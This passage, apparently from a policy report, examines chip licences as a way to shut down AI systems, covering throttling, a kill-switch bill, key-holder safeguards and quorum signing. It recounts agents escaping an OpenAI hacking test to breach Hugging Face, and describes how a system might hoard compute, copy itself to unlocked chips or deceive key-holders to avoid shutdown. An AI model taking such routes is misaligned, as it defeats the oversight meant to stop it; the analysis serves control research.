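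An allowance also limits how much work a chip can do, not how long it can wait to do it. Each of Petrie's embedded blocks counts down only when it performs an operation, so an idle chip keeps its allowance for as long as it has power. A system that expected to lose its licences could pause and save its last day of computing for when it would be more useful. The 0.7% limit would still hold, but the key-holder couldn't name a date by which the danger would be over. A meter that counts clock cycles keeps running while a chip is idle, so it measures training poorly but works well as a timer, unless somebody can slow the clock.

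If someone can get to the building, cutting the electricity is faster than waiting for the chips' licences to run out. The two methods work well together because, after a power cut, nobody can restart chips that have embedded security blocks without the key-holder. Firmware-locked chips would still need monitoring if their owner had stored licences.

### Slowing down, stopping, and who else is affected

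Chips could also slow down when their allowance runs out instead of stopping. Aguirre thought this might be preferable because processes could continue without disruption, "just rather ineffectively". In practice, slowing a training run differs little from stopping it. If the illustrative cluster dropped to 1% of its speed with 80% of the run left, it would need about 32 years to finish.

Whether chips are slowed or stopped matters much more for a finished model than for one still in training. At 1% speed, 100,000 chips still do as much work as 1,000 chips at full speed. Each answer would take a hundred times as long, which would ruin most commercial services, but a system that was breaking into computers might still succeed despite the delay. A regulator worried about what a system is doing now, rather than what it might become with more training, needs a full stop.

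Slowing a system is more useful than shutting it off when nobody is sure that it is dangerous. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes hardware that could slow AI workloads by varying amounts while they run, with little effect on the rest of the machine. It is meant for cases where an AI system's intentions are unclear and the system can't simply be classed as safe or dangerous. The design mostly reuses mechanisms that processors already have. A regulator could start with a mild slowdown and increase it as evidence of danger grew, whereas a licence lock offers only one response. FlexHEG's designers suggest a compromise in which an unlicensed chip may still carry out a basic set of safe actions.

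The key-holder also has to choose how many chips to cut off. Stopping one cluster costs its owner about $4.8 million a day, at the $2 an hour assumed earlier, without affecting anyone else. Petrie also suggests that regulators could delay licences more broadly if they discovered very dangerous capabilities in a leading system. This might be necessary if several companies had used the same dangerous training method, or if nobody knew where a system was running. For a million chips, the idle hardware alone would cost $48 million a day. Customers would lose much more, since hospitals, banks and software companies unconnected to the dangerous system might depend on those chips.

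A longer renewal interval has an advantage here. If the key-holder suspends a whole class of chips that have a week of allowance left, it has a week to identify the innocent owners and renew their licences before the chips stop. With hourly licences, the chips stop almost at once, and the key-holder has to identify the innocent owners while their services are down.

To stop just one cluster, the key-holder must know which requests come from it. Firmware licences make this easy because they name the chip they are for. But in Petrie's main embedded design, the challenge is only a random number, so the owner of a suspended cluster could send its challenges to a friendly company, which would submit them as its own and pass back the licences. The key-holder could limit this by registering each company's chips and refusing requests for more licences than those chips could use, or by putting an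 ID in each challenge.

### Four runaway systems

The switch works best on a model that is still in training in one known cluster, because the key-holder has a list of the chips and no other chips are doing the work. Letting the chips' authorization lapse doesn't delete anything, however. The latest checkpoint stays on the cluster's storage, and anyone who can copy it can continue training on other chips, so somebody still has to secure the files.

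A model that is serving users from many sites is harder to cut off, because each licence covers a chip rather than a model, and the same chip may also run other services. Cloud software also tends to move a service to working machines when others fail, so if the licences at one site lapsed, the model might start again at another. The key-holder would have to withhold licences from every chip that might run the model, or ask the cloud companies for help. Ansari notes that these companies can already suspend an account, limit a customer's access to accelerators, or refuse to run an unlicensed model. As long as the companies cooperate, these measures work faster than letting licences lapse and do less harm to other customers. The threat of withholding licences is more useful against a company that won't cooperate.

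Withholding licences does not stop a copy of the model that is already on chips without locks, whether somebody put it there or the model copied itself. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 GB, and a single server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory. Finding every such server in the world would be very difficult. Licences could still contain the copy by keeping it off most of the large clusters, which it would need to train a much stronger successor or to run in huge numbers. But withholding them can shut the model down only before it gets out, which makes noticing a problem quickly even more important.

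Finally, a system could influence the people who issue the licences, which is the exception Aguirre allowed for. A signature is still valid if the person who approved it was deceived, bribed or threatened. If renewals are automatic, the system only has to persuade people that nothing is wrong, or hide the evidence from them. It could also attack the computer that signs the licences.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists systems that actively prevent their own shutdown as an additional problem for off-switches. It also describes how hard it is to check that emergency procedures will withstand both human error and exploitation by increasingly capable AI. Chip locks move part of this problem from the data centre to the key-holder's office. This is an improvement if the office is small, well guarded and separate from the systems it oversees, but not if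 the key-holder relies on the suspect model to read safety reports. Several independent key-holders would also help.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents built on two OpenAI models got out of an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test used OpenAI's own systems, so chip locks, if they had existed, would have been on the right machines. The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

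| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the test; on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 5–6 July | After another alert, responders find a serious compromise of an internal service and replace the service |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet from the rebuilt system |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
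| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and blocks the test completely |
| 23 July | OpenAI has shut down all known work involving the main model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from that family |

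Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents took part in unsanctioned communication between 7 and 13 July. He was one of three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at that week. In their introduction, which beSpacific reposted in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators say they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and focused mostly on that period. The decision of 27 June and the response of 19 July fall outside it, so the evidence on them comes mainly from OpenAI.

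Eleven and a half days passed between the agents reaching the internet and the alert of 19 July. With daily licences, the chips would have needed 11 or 12 renewals in that time. The key-holder would have had no reason to let the licences lapse until someone noticed the problem, because the tests were authorised, the chips were in the right place, and a meter would have shown ordinary computing.

Hugging Face's announcement would not have been enough either. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack while its source was still unknown. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. When the announcement came out on 16 July, the attack was already over, and a key-holder who read it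 wouldn't have known which cluster to cut off. The key-holder could only have suspended every chip that might be responsible, at enormous cost.

The alert of 27 June was a better opportunity. If OpenAI or an outside key-holder had decided then to stop the chips, daily licences would have run out by 28 June and weekly ones by 4 July, a week before the attack. But the staff who investigated the alert chose to let the test continue. A rule blocking licence renewal during any open security alert would have overridden them, but it would also stop many harmless runs. The rule might only have delayed the problem. After the more serious alert of 5 July, OpenAI made repairs that it considered sufficient to resume testing, and a key-holder relying on the same information would probably have agreed. OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

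After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the test. If the key-holder had stopped signing at that moment, daily licences would have run out by 17:37 on 20 July, about when OpenAI finished blocking the test by ordinary means. A day is a long time in such an incident, since the agents at Hugging Face went from running code on one machine to broad control of several clusters in less than 13 hours. In an emergency, it is better to rely on company staff who can cancel a job, provided that they still control the system. Their control was less certain than usual on 19 July, because agents had gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

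Letting licences lapse would have helped most in the clean-up. OpenAI did not find the last version of the model, which had been getting little use, until 29 July. Withholding daily licences from all its research chips on 20 July would have stopped every copy on them by 21 July, including forgotten ones, along with the rest of OpenAI's research on those chips. OpenAI could then have renewed licences project by project as it checked them.

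### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI announced its role in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the US Congress. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their own systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The company would carry out the order. Anadolu, a news agency, points out that officials would have no shutdown button of their own and no direct access to the company's servers.

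The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour and the illustrative run's utilisation, that is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, between the EU and Californian thresholds. If cloud prices halved, the limit would rise to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, even as better algorithms let developers achieve more with each operation. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could exclude a new model, which has no revenue from the year before. The Secretary could change these definitions by rule each year, so the gap could be temporary.

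Companies would have to be able to stop a model answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of the following had occurred:

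- somebody or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own parameters without permission.

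None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption may exclude the incident that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the test stopped being controlled once the agents entered another company's systems. Even so, the bill would leave a serious gap if it covered unreleased models only after an escape, because developers often test their most capable systems before releasing them.

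A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days of learning about them. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher figure is about four times the daily rent of the illustrative cluster, but a company racing to build a very valuable model might still decide to pay it.

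The bill would work better than a chip licence against a model that serves users from many sites, because the company knows where its model is running and can stop it without affecting other work on the same chips. Neither measure would stop a copy on somebody else's unlocked hardware. Only the chip licence would work against a company that ignores the order or has lost control of its machines. The government could order the company to stop the model, and the key-holder could withhold licences if the company doesn't comply.

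*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office, argues that the government needs clear authority for such orders. According to the announcement, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The announcement also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down.

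Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a power quickly enough to deal with a cyberattack. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, since it was over before OpenAI knew about it. He also expects companies to do the minimum required instead of competing on safety, and points out that US law doesn't govern Chinese systems. His most serious objection is that a government could abuse the power to shut off a technology people use to communicate. The article cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly over fears for free speech.

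Chip licences would partly address the objection about foreign systems, because a locked chip needs permission to run wherever it is. But they would make abuse easier. Under the bill, the government has to issue an order, the company knows about it, Congress receives a report, and a court can review it. A key-holder could shut off chips without any of these steps by no longer signing licences. Any law that created a chip licence would need at least the same protections, and probably a duty to give reasons before a licence lapsed.

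TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about what would happen to companies that depend on a model if the government shut it down. The bill rightly provides for backup systems and earlier versions, but this is only a partial answer because a lapse across a whole class of chips would also stop a backup that ran on the same kind of hardware.

The bill has support in both parties, partly because its supporters present it as an alternative to slowing AI down. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Lieu and the Republican Brett Guthrie both rejected a slowdown on 8 October and supported a kill switch. On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on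 3 January 2027. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan AI bills there, but calls their scope and timing uncertain while a Republican is president.

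## Choosing who holds the keys

A key-holder can stop a chip by leaving a licence request unanswered until the chip goes idle, without issuing an order that the owner could read and challenge. The owner may not be able to tell whether the request went unanswered because of a policy, a grudge or a broken server.

People who controlled the only signing key could favour one AI company by renewing its licences within minutes while a competitor waited for days. They could cut off a firm that had criticised them. They could demand concessions from anyone whose business depended on locked chips, and the threat might work even if they never refused a licence. A mistake could do as much harm, since deleting the wrong line from a list would stop a hospital's software.

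### A precedent in electricity meters

Electricity companies faced a similar problem when they began installing smart meters that they could switch off remotely. They wanted the switch mainly so that they could move non-paying customers onto prepayment without the expense of court orders and home visits. *Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) warned that the switch was a serious new weakness. In the paper's worst case, an attacker takes over a country's central control system, tells tens of millions of meters to cut the supply, and then changes the meters' cryptographic keys so that nobody can switch them back on. Electricians and householders would have to bypass the meters by hand. Some homes would have no power for weeks, and replacing the meters would take years.

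Whoever controls the switch could also use it for new purposes. Britain planned to route all communication with its meters through a government centre, and Anderson and Fuloria noted that officials could then cut off power to families who missed an energy-saving target. They saw no immediate threat of this but expected the possibility to make people uneasy.

An electricity meter supplies power until it receives a command to stop, so a thief who steals the right key can cause a blackout, but someone who only jams the signals can't. Locked chips stop unless their licences are renewed, so anyone who blocked the key-holder's renewals for longer than the chips' allowance could shut down all of them without stealing a key. A stolen key would mostly help people keep the chips running.

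One safeguard proposed for energy meters is hard to copy for chips. Anderson and Fuloria suggested that energy companies might need the regulator's signature to take over another company's meters, and that the regulator could keep its key in equipment that allowed only a few thousand takeovers a day. This limits the damage because every takeover needs a signed message. A chip that shuts off when its authorization lapses needs no message, so a cap on messages wouldn't limit shutoffs. A chip regime could come close to the same protection by renewing every registered chip automatically and limiting how many chips officials could remove from the register in a day. That would slow down a mass removal, but it wouldn't help if the signing server failed and renewals stopped.

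### Rules for the key-holder

A law could protect owners by listing the permitted reasons for withholding a licence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that governments commit to using such a system only against real threats to international security, and write protections against abuse into national laws or even constitutions. This should help where courts are independent and officials obey them, but it offers much less protection from a government that can describe almost anything as a security threat. An owner whose key-holder is in another country may also have no court to go to.

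Advance notice would make refusals visible before they did any harm. Anderson and Fuloria thought that customers should get about fourteen days' notice before a meter switched to prepayment, which would also expose an attack before it took effect. But fourteen days is nearly 10% of the illustrative training run, and no regulator could wait that long to stop a dangerous system. The law would need an emergency procedure, and officials would be tempted to use it for ordinary disputes. One remedy is to make an emergency refusal expire after a week unless a judge confirms it.

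A right of appeal has a similar weakness, because winning the case doesn't produce a licence. If the key-holder delays or ignores the judgment, the chips stay idle. A court could fine the officials responsible or hold a signing key of its own.

Public logs are the best safeguard against favouritism, provided that they record every licence request and the time it arrived. A list of licences leaves out everyone who didn't receive one. With the requests included, an auditor could also see if one company had waited days for a licence that its competitor got in minutes. Petrie and Aarne point out a related problem with updates to a chip's rules. A signature proves that somebody signed an update, but proving that they didn't would probably take evidence from every device that contains their private key. Somebody other than the key-holder should keep the licence log. Even a perfect log only exposes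 abuse afterwards, which may be too late for a company that has already lost its customers.

Having to pay compensation could make a key-holder more careful about idling chips by mistake. But a regulator that must pay for wrongly refusing a licence, but not for wrongly renewing one, will hesitate to stop a system that might be dangerous. Anderson and Fuloria wondered whether an energy regulator would be as keen to control everything if it took on liability along with the power, and the same question applies to a regulator of AI chips.

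### Isolated and critical systems

Some of the most important computers aren't connected to outside networks. Another LessWrong post, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, proposed that data-centre chips stop working unless they regularly received a "green light" from a regulator. The regulator would withhold it from owners who refused inspections or couldn't account for their chips.

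A commenter objected that chips that had to contact a regulator would be useless on isolated systems, which organisations set up to protect personal data, commercial secrets or classified information. The commenter added that whoever controlled approval could also shut down any critical infrastructure that relied on a large number of GPUs, and thought either problem would severely damage national security.

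The author replied that a chip doesn't need to send any messages. It needs only a small cryptographic token, which somebody could carry into an isolated site. Regulators could create a separate process for systems where even this was impossible. Another commenter saw no difficulty, because the regulator could sign a file containing the chip's ID and the length of the licence, and the site could run its own licence server inside the isolated network.

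These replies largely answer the first objection. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) has owners of isolated chips collect the chips' IDs and send them to the regulator by email or through a website. Petrie and Aarne suggest bringing licences in through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. Petrie's embedded blocks are more awkward, because their challenges have to leave the site first. With all of these methods, the regulator also learns roughly how many chips a secret programme has.

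The second objection is still a good one. The key-holder can refuse to sign a licence whether it would arrive by courier or over the internet. A local licence server that only stores licences from outside doesn't change this, because the site has to stop when they run out. If the server has a signing key, the site becomes its own key-holder and no outsider can stop it. Governments may well insist on having such a key for their armed forces, which would leave military AI outside the regime.

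Civilian services could have longer licences instead. A 90-day allowance would give a hospital that long to go to court or find other computers before a refusal affected its patients. But the same licence could be used for training. At the rate in the illustrative run, 1,000 chips would do about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and 10,000 would do 3.1 × 10^25, three times the EU's threshold. Long licences are therefore reasonable for small clusters, but for large ones only if something prevents the chips from working together on a training run.

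A chip could also have a fixed emergency allowance that its owner could use once before the next licence. Many prepayment meters have a similar "reserve tank", which gives customers about 20 extra kilowatt-hours at the press of a button when their credit runs out. A three-day allowance would cover many outages, but the illustrative cluster could perform about 10^25 FLOP in that time, so the regulator might want to leave the reserve out of chips meant for the largest clusters.

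A more radical protection is FlexHEG's permanent basic version, which nobody can switch off. It would let small clusters run anything, and Aarne and Petrie suggest it could also always allow certain approved work, such as answering questions with a model that the authorities have confirmed to be safe. This reduces the key-holder's power instead of relying on them to use it well. But nobody could withdraw the permission if the approved model later turned out to be dangerous. Petrie and Aarne add that nobody could fix security flaws in the permanent version without the users' cooperation.

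### Who could do the job

The four most plausible candidates have quite different weaknesses:

| Candidate | Main attraction | Main weakness | Most suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Already signs firmware and runs servers for its customers | Would have to refuse its own customers | Delivering licences |
| National regulator | Answers to one country's laws and courts | May favour its own government, army and companies | Licensing within one country |
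| Court | Hears both sides and gives reasons | Too slow to decide routine renewals | Appeals and release of backup keys |
| Treaty body | Gives rival states a say | Nobody has created one, and disputes could paralyse it | Limits on the largest runs |

Petrie thinks chip makers should probably not make licensing decisions, because they could have a conflict of interest. Refusing licences to customers brings bad publicity, so a chip maker may be too lenient. The LessWrong post, by contrast, predicts that Nvidia will accept even onerous regulation that protects it from competition, and perhaps press for stricter checks that smaller chip makers would struggle to afford.

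Petrie would still let the maker distribute licences from its existing servers after the regulator had signed them. The maker then couldn't approve anyone by accident, but it could delay delivery, so owners should also be able to collect licences directly from the regulator.

Under the firmware design, the maker would still keep a great deal of power. It signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key, so it could release a version with a different key or no lock. Petrie worries about a thief who steals the maker's key or an employee who adds a back door, but a government could also order its own chip company to release such a version. Requiring an outside signature on firmware would prevent this, though existing chips check only the maker's signature.

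A national regulator is the simplest choice for a domestic law. The LessWrong post assumes that US agencies would license hardware sold to US entities, and that other countries would set up their own agencies. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government which issues a separate licence for every device gains substantially more power over individual users. They describe a weaker alternative in which a chip works only if it is close enough to an authorised server. The server's owner can decide where chips may run, but can't single out one company's chips in a shared building. This would protect critics better than individual licences do, but it would be much less useful for stopping one dangerous project.

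A court can't examine thousands of licence renewals a day, but it could have a key that it uses only when it overturns the regulator's refusal to renew one. The chips would accept a licence from either the regulator or the court, so the court's judgment would take effect even if the regulator refused to cooperate. Thieves would have a second key to steal, so the court would have to guard its key as carefully as the regulator guards its own.

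Rival states making rules together would find a national key-holder hard to accept, because it could switch off foreign customers. Aarne and Petrie expect that some international body would eventually have to oversee the hardware. But that body wouldn't need to hold the only key, and most published designs would divide the power to sign.

### How many signatures a licence should need

In quorum signing, a licence is valid only if a set number of key-holders have signed it. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that does this for firmware updates, and it would work equally well for licences. The chip checks each signature against a list of public keys, ignores any from unknown signers, counts each signer once, and accepts the file once it finds enough valid signatures.

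The main trade-off is between wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. If a licence needs signatures from k of n key-holders, then any n − k + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Requiring more signatures therefore makes it easier for a few key-holders to shut chips down.

Suppose that there are three key-holders, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a licence, whatever the others do. If all three must sign, the chips keep running only if nobody makes this mistake, which has a probability of 0.95³, or 85.7%. They stop wrongly in the other 14.3% of cases. The same calculation works for wrongful approvals, if each key-holder also has a 5% chance of signing a licence that it should refuse:

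| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Chips wrongly stop | Chips wrongly run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| One of three | 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

An error rate of 5% might be plausible for difficult decisions about new training runs, but it would be far too high for routine weekly renewals. If all three key-holders had to sign each renewal, an honest owner's chips would stop about seven times a year. To keep the chance of any wrongful stop below 1% a year, each key-holder could wrongly refuse only once in about 15,500 weekly decisions. If two of the three signatures were enough, each could wrongly refuse once in about 125 decisions, and if one were enough, once in about 17.

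The two most explicit international proposals make opposite choices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so nobody could disable it unless all of those states agreed. This protects a country from its rivals. But it also lets a country keep its own dangerous project running by signing its own licences, and lets an owner whom one state refuses apply to a more permissive one.

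In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed that industrial-scale AI chips run only if they receive signatures every week from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. The aim would be to allow a cut of 90–99% in the world's available computing power for a year or two at a critical moment. Buterin would support this only if he became convinced that making people legally liable for harm from AI was not enough.

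The three signatures in Buterin's scheme wouldn't name a device. They would work on every chip, so the signers couldn't license one company without licensing all the others. Buterin thinks that militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and that governments exempt their armed forces from safety laws by default. Shared signatures would make such exemptions difficult. They would also prevent the signers from favouring a company or punishing a critic, which a log or an appeal can't do. An isolated site would only have to bring in a public file each week, and wouldn't have to send anything out.

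But signers who can't single anyone out can't approve one training run and refuse another, or stop one runaway cluster. They can only stop everyone, including the hospitals and banks, and any one of the three bodies could do this alone. In one respect, the power to coerce people would be greater than under a single key-holder, because three organisations could make the threat. Buterin accepts a soft pause of nearly all industrial AI computing because he expects to need it only in an emergency.

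Buterin's chips would also need a clock that the owner couldn't set back. Otherwise, because the signatures would be public, an owner could save a year's worth and use them later on chips that had been in storage. Buterin hopes the annoyance of getting online once a week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices. He calls the idea a stopgap, since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

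Requiring two signatures out of three, which Petrie mentions as an example, is a sensible compromise if the key-holders make their mistakes separately, but they often won't. Allied governments share intelligence, so one false report could lead all of them to refuse. They may buy the same signing equipment, rely on the same network or use the same AI system to assess safety reports. One government could also put pressure on the others. Suppose that once in every hundred decisions a false alarm leads all three key-holders to refuse, and that they otherwise make separate mistakes at the 5% rate. If two signatures out of three are required, wrongful stops rise from 0.7% to 1.7%. If only one is required, they rise from 0.01% to 1%, about 80 times as many. Adding more key-holders would hardly reduce that 1%. Choosing key-holders with different equipment, advisers and political interests would help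 more.

A regime could require different numbers of signatures for different licences. Small clusters and hospitals might need only one signature out of three, so that a single official or failed server couldn't stop them. Chips in the largest clusters might need all three, because a wrongful approval there could be much more dangerous and an idle week is tolerable. A developer might try to move chips that need only one signature into a large cluster, so inspectors would still have to check how owners had connected their chips.

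### Stolen, destroyed and replaced keys

Quorum signing also affects how well the regime withstands lost or stolen keys. If a licence needs two signatures out of three, the regime can survive the loss or theft of one key. If it needs all three, a thief has to steal all three keys, but losing any one could stop every chip. If it needs three out of five, the regime can lose two keys and still issue licences, and two stolen keys aren't enough to issue one.

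Petrie recommends storing each key in a certified hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can sign messages without revealing the key, and strictly controlling access to every site that stores a key. The backups he proposes protect against a fire or a malicious employee who deletes the key, but each backup is another target for a thief. Splitting a key into pieces, so that no single piece is enough to rebuild it, reduces this problem.

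The theft of a signing key is especially hard to repair because chip owners control which messages reach their chips. If somebody steals a key and sells forged licences, the regulator can create a new key and the chip maker can put it into a firmware update. Honest owners will install the update, but the thief's customers will keep the old firmware because it still accepts the forgeries. Requiring a chip to update before it receives another licence doesn't help, because the thief writes the forged licences and can leave that requirement out.

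The best defence against key theft is to limit in advance what each key can do. Petrie's separate keys for different batches of chips would do this. If a million chips had ten keys between them, each key would control 100,000 chips, which is still enough for the whole illustrative run. Aarne and Petrie would assign devices to customers at random, so that nobody could deliberately buy a whole batch with a manufacturing flaw. This would also make a stolen key less useful, because an owner of 100,000 chips would have only about 10,000 from each batch and would need several stolen keys to unlock most of the cluster.

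Keys could also expire. Anderson and Fuloria describe a system in which the regulator signs the energy companies' keys, and each meter checks for that signature before accepting a key. A chip regime could likewise keep a rarely used master key offline and use it to approve a new signing key each year. A stolen signing key would stop working at the end of the year if the chip had a reliable clock. The master key would need even better protection, since anyone who stole it could approve signing keys indefinitely.

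For an electricity meter, Anderson and Fuloria would install two public keys from the start: the manufacturer's usual key and a backup that differs from country to country. The private half of the backup might stay in a bank vault until the energy regulator applied to a court for it. If somebody stole the usual key, the regulator could use the backup to approve a replacement. This separation helps because an employee with access to the daily signing system wouldn't have access to the vault. On a chip, a backup would be most useful if an attacker used the stolen key to disable chips, because honest owners would load whatever was approved with the backup and their chips would run again.

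A thief can also use stolen keys for sabotage. In Petrie's firmware design, each new licence must have a higher serial number than the last, so a thief could sign a licence with the highest possible number and trick an owner into loading it. The chip would then reject every later genuine licence. The firmware could prevent this by refusing serial numbers that jump too far ahead. Flaws like this are why designers should publish the format and invite outsiders to attack it, as Anderson and Fuloria urged for meters.

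Key-holders will also change over the life of a chip. A government may fall, or a treaty may gain a new member. Anderson and Fuloria noticed that a fixed list of companies' keys would keep new companies out of the energy market. They considered letting any three existing companies admit a new one, but expected those companies to stall because they had no commercial reason to welcome a competitor. Treaty members might be just as slow to share control over chips.

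Petrie and Aarne would let an approved update change who can sign later updates. This allows new members to join, but it also lets a group with enough votes to change the list take complete control. If two out of three key-holders can replace a key, they can replace the third key-holder's with one of their own. Requiring all three to agree prevents this, but then nobody can remove a key-holder who has become corrupt. When the public keys are part of the circuit, as in Petrie's embedded blocks, even a unanimous group can't change the list. Threshold signing is a partial way around this. Several people each hold a share of one private key and together produce a single signature. They can issue new shares to new people without changing the public key, but everyone has to trust the former members to destroy their old shares.

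### Who may change the rules

Whoever can change the rules that FlexHEG chips enforce may have more power than the people who sign the licences. Petrie and Aarne would require different numbers of signatures for different changes. Replacing the whole system might require a large majority, while adjusting a setting within a fixed range might require a smaller one.

For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie prefer a small group of major states, called approvers, each of which must sign every new rule. Smaller countries could share one approver's position. Requiring every approver's signature makes it difficult to use the rules for one group's political aims. However, it also lets the state most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules are, and agreement may take longer than the technology allows.

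The alternative is to give each state a number of votes. Other states could then combine against one member, perhaps by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that member, or by pressing it to share its technology. A major state would therefore want enough votes to block a change by itself. If a change needs k out of n votes, blocking it takes n − k + 1. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, a state with three can't block it, because the other seven are enough.

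Each version of the rules would expire after a set period, such as three months, so that owners have to install the next one. If the approvers couldn't agree on a new version in time, every chip would lock or fall back to a basic set of rules. An approver that had secretly learned to bypass the locks on its own chips could then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign anything.

Aarne and Petrie would let some approvers extend the current version. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If a majority had to sign, two states out of three could threaten to let the third's chips expire. Inspectors could query chips for the version they were running, but a government might claim to have lost some in transit. A more promising safeguard is to keep each approver's key inside a device that numbers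 everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. They add that some people might welcome the veto, since AI development would then need the consent of every major state.

The veto is most dangerous when there is a flaw to repair. A state that discovered how to unlock large numbers of chips could refuse to sign the update that would fix them, and could become the only state free of the rules. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make this kind of agreement unacceptable to important governments. Letting a majority approve urgent repairs would reduce the risk, but a chip can't easily distinguish a repair from a new restriction. Although it can check that a number is within an agreed range, it can't determine the purpose of new code.

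## Getting the requirement onto chips

A key-holder can't control chips until someone puts locks on them. The five main ways of doing this would cover very different groups of chips.

| Route | Who must agree | What might move them | Chips it would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Legislature and, in the US, the president | A serious accident, smuggling, fear of a rival | New chips used at home or abroad, depending on the law |
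| Condition of export | Commerce Department and foreign buyers | Smuggling; the chance to buy more chips | New chips sent abroad |
| Condition of subsidy | The agency that pays and the company that takes the money | Money | Whatever the contract covers |
| Firmware update | Chip maker and owner | A legal duty, or continued support from the maker | Compatible chips already sold |
| Voluntary use | Owner and chip maker | Protection against theft | Chips of willing owners |

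A mandate is the most dependable way to put locks on new chips in American data centres, because it doesn't need the owners' consent. It would require an act of Congress. Since Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, a rule for American designers could also cover most chips used abroad. But the companies with the largest clusters would be affected first, and they can afford to lobby against it. A serious accident would probably do more than smuggling to overcome their resistance, because smuggling is a reason to lock exported chips but not domestic ones.

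The Commerce Department could act sooner. It already has broad authority to allow or block advanced chip exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, so it could probably make a lock a condition of an export licence. Foreign buyers might accept a lock if the alternative was fewer chips. For example, in November 2026 the department announced limits on shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and a data-centre company there might well prefer a locked chip to none. But an export condition wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States, so it wouldn't affect the illustrative run if all 100,000 chips were in Texas.

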